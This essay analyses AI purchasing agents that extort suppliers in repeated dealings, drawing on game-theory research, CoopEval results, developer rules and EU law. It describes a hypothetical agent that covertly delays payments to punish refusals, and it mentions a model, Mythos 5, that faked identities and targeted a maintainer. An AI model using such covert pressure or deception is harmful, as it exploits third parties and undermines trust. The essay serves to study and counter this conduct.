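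Developers can't safely rely on the morals a model has already learned to prevent extortion. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) put models into repeated dilemmas with an explicit moral context, and the models often failed to act morally, particularly when doing so lowered their payoffs.

### Teaching an agent to reciprocate

*Advantage alignment* is an opponent-shaping method that trains an agent to return good treatment. It estimates how much better or worse than usual each move is for the agent and for its partner. Training then strengthens moves that help the partner if the interaction has gone well for the agent, and moves that hurt the partner if it has gone badly.

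Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, applied the method to a seven-billion-parameter model and repeated the training with eight random seeds. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents earned nearly the full cooperative payoff with each other and with a partner that always cooperated, but defected against a partner that always defected. In a more complicated game, they cooperated with agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards and avoided exploitation by agents trained on their own rewards.

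The result with the constant cooperator is the encouraging one, because an agent that only maximised its income would have exploited that partner. But it doesn't rule out mild extortion, which can also look nearly cooperative. With the conventional payoffs, an extortioner with χ = 1.1 averages 3.08 points against a constant cooperator, which averages 2.89. The partners in this comparison were programs and other models, so it is unknown how these agents would treat a person who learns to give in.

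### Changing the rules of the game

Training-based remedies help only if developers and operators want to use them. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, therefore looked for arrangements that make cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents. They told six versions of language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, to maximise their own points in four dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other.

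In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the average after a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that scored best.

| Arrangement | How it works | Average score | After switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One round with no further dealings | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | Same partners, 80% chance of another round | 0.59 | 0.99 |
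| Reputation, short record | New partners each round, with the partner's recent history | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, long record | The same, plus the history of the partner's earlier partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | Players may let a third party choose for them by a published plan | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on their moves | 0.80 | 1.00 |

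In theory, all these arrangements can sustain full cooperation, although Tewolde and colleagues prove only a weaker version of this for the short record. Constant defection is also an equilibrium. Reputation may have scored low partly because the models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one with no history.

The averages are also weak evidence about extortion, because they measure how much the players earned together and not how they divided it. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, which is possible only if other players earned less than 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, with wide variation, and the researchers describe the model as sometimes "overly nice". An arrangement can evidently increase cooperation and still leave one side with most of the benefit.

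### What a supplier could use

A firm's agent can extort a supplier it deals with every week because their interactions repeat. For the agent to gain a reputation, suppliers would have to pool their records, perhaps through a trade association. Publishing a single dispute rate for each firm might do harm, since the trusters in D'Arcangelo and colleagues' experiment put up with more cheating when they could see a long record. It would be more useful to publish how often the agent disputes invoices after a supplier refuses it something and how often it does so after a concession.

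A marketplace could act as mediator by holding the firm's payment and releasing it under a published rule. But the firm would have to agree, and if its agent earns 3.73 points a round, it has no reason to accept an arrangement under which the agent would earn 3. In CoopEval, by contrast, all the players stood to gain from a mediator because nearly everyone defected in the original game.

Contracts face the same obstacle once extortion is under way, but firms usually sign them before the relationship begins. Suppose a clause makes the firm compensate the supplier whenever the firm's agent disputes an invoice for an order that arrived on time. With the conventional payoffs, the agent gains 2 points from such a dispute, so compensation of more than 2 points removes the profit. If the supplier can prove only half the cases, the compensation has to exceed 4 points. Proving a case also takes time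 and money. A small supplier often has to sign the firm's standard terms, whereas each player in CoopEval could propose a contract and vote on the other proposals.

Tewolde and colleagues also warn that the same arrangements can support collusion. Purchasing agents for several firms could use a mediator to agree on how hard to press a shared supplier.

### Somewhere else to go

A supplier with other possible customers can leave, so an extortioner can keep the supplier only by offering at least what it could earn elsewhere. The table shows how much this limits an agent facing a supplier that always cooperates while it stays.

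| Supplier's earnings elsewhere, per round | Highest χ the supplier will accept | Agent's average at that χ |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.56 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 3.67 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 4.00 |
| 1 | No limit | Below 4.33 |

Switching costs weaken the protection. Suppose another customer would pay the supplier the equivalent of 2.8 points a round for the next 50 rounds. Without switching costs, that offer would hold χ below about 1.2. If moving costs the supplier 30 points in lost orders and new equipment, the offer is worth only 2.2 points a round, and the agent can raise χ to about 2.1. A regulator who made switching cheaper could therefore reduce extortion without detecting it.

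Leaving also helps only if the alternative is better. If most large customers use purchasing agents built on the same model with similar instructions, a supplier may get the same treatment everywhere. The firm using the agent can leave too. In the experiment by Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, almost half of the players who could replace their partners became extortioners, and they gained from it.

### Disclosure and a bargaining agent of one's own

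In the experiments, telling people they faced a machine made some less cooperative and others more willing to give in. The supplier would learn more from being told whether anyone at the firm reviews refusals and how to reach that person. On the earlier figures, resisting for the first tenth of a long relationship is worthwhile for even a 5% chance of better terms, so a named manager who can overrule the agent could be enough to justify a refusal.

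The supplier could also have its own agent do the bargaining. The agent could keep complete records, notice patterns the owner would miss, and hold out without getting tired or anxious, though the owner would still need enough money to survive the dispute. If more than about 27% of a firm's suppliers had agents that answered like tit-for-tat, a purchasing agent that treated everyone alike would lose by extorting, which would also protect the other suppliers. But a purchasing agent that could recognise the suppliers' agents would concentrate on people who bargained for themselves.

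The quality of the supplier's agent matters too. When mediation was available in CoopEval, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning averaged 0.87, while the much older GPT-4o averaged 0.24. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that letting the mediator decide was its best move, but then picked a move at random to stay unpredictable. A small business that uses an old or cheap model could do badly against a large firm's newer one.

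### What the developers' rules cover

Rules against lying and threats would catch some extortionate agents, but an agent that does neither is harder to catch. Suppose the packaging contract allows the firm 60 days to pay, and its agent normally pays in 30. Whenever the supplier refuses a discount, the agent waits until day 60, then goes back to paying in 30 once the supplier concedes, without ever mentioning the connection.

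*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. An operator may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against their basic interests. By default, Claude should not manipulate users against those interests, for example through false urgency or threats, whatever the operator says.

Whether this protects the supplier may depend on how the firm has set up its software. A supplier who types into the firm's chat portal seems to be a user, but if Claude reads the supplier's emails on the firm's behalf, the supplier is the other party in a negotiation. Claude should then be honest and considerate toward the supplier without representing their interests.

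The constitution might not protect even a user from the 60-day agent. It defines manipulation as influence by illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency, and it allows accurate appeals to self-interest. A supplier who works out that refusals lead to late payment is reasoning soundly. Blaming the delay on a processing problem would break the honesty rules, but it is not clear that staying silent would.

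The provisions on harm come closer to forbidding extortion. Under them, Claude should not cause significant harm to third parties on an operator's behalf, and it is held to a higher standard for what it does unasked than for what it is instructed to do. An agent that invented the 60-day tactic would therefore be more clearly at fault than one carrying out the firm's policy.

Askell and Carlsmith also observe that Claude talks to so many people that it is in "an unusually repeated game", where dishonesty in one place can damage trust everywhere. The same reasoning applies to extortion, but Anthropic would bear much of the damage to Claude's reputation, while the operator would keep the savings.

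OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company reorganised around five values in October 2026, according to its post *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes one of them, human agency, as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Another, care, includes attention to professional norms and to the circumstances of those affected. Developers can direct their own applications within limits set by OpenAI.

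The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* ruled out using the company's models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the October 2026 update left such red lines unchanged. The value of human agency fits the case of the 60-day agent better than the ban on manipulation does, because a hidden penalty makes the choice harder for the supplier to understand. Professional norms count in the agent's favor, since many firms pay on the last permitted day.

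Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to guide a model through difficult cases, and this would be one. Two of the additions he describes could still help. One bars models from getting around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly, so an agent told not to pressure suppliers shouldn't do it through payment dates. The other requires them to treat the side effects of their actions as real even if the task looks like a simulation, which would have removed the excuse Mythos 5 gave itself for targeting a maintainer.

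Neither document guarantees that models will behave as it describes. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that training may fall short of their aims and that some specialised models don't fully fit the constitution. Mythos 5 created fake identities even though Anthropic wants its models to be honest.

### What the law covers

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

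A lawyer for the supplier could argue that a concession isn't informed if the agent hides what it depends on. The firm could answer that its agent said nothing false and used a right the contract gave it. The supplier would also have to show significant harm. Delayed payments might ruin a supplier short of cash, but for most suppliers each delay is a minor loss. The Act's preamble also favours the firm, because it says that common and legitimate commercial practices are not manipulative in themselves.

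A second ban in the same article covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A packaging business's dependence on one customer is an economic situation in the ordinary sense, but the preamble's example is extreme poverty, so a court might well decide that the ban doesn't cover it.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI applies to model developers. Those with the most capable models are expected to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, which the code describes as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. A model that pressured thousands of small suppliers might reach a large enough population to fit this description, but it would be changing their incentives more than persuading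 them.

Older commercial law sometimes fits better because it concerns what a buyer does to a supplier, whether or not the supplier understood it. A 2019 EU directive on farm and food products forbids larger buyers to retaliate commercially against smaller suppliers for exercising their contractual or legal rights, which arguably include holding a buyer to the agreed price. The directive doesn't cover packaging, but a developer or regulator could write a similar rule for AI agents in any trade, forbidding them to withhold what they already owe because the other side has refused a concession.

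The 60-day agent would still comply, because the firm owes nothing until day 60. A second rule could require firms to announce any terms that depend on a concession. The agent would then be openly offering faster payment in return for a discount, which is ordinary business. The supplier could work out what the faster payment was worth and compare the offer with other customers' terms. A tester could check both rules by giving the agent the same invoice after a refusal and after a concession. But if every customer announced equally harsh terms, the supplier would have no better offer to accept, even though it knew exactly how much it was losing.
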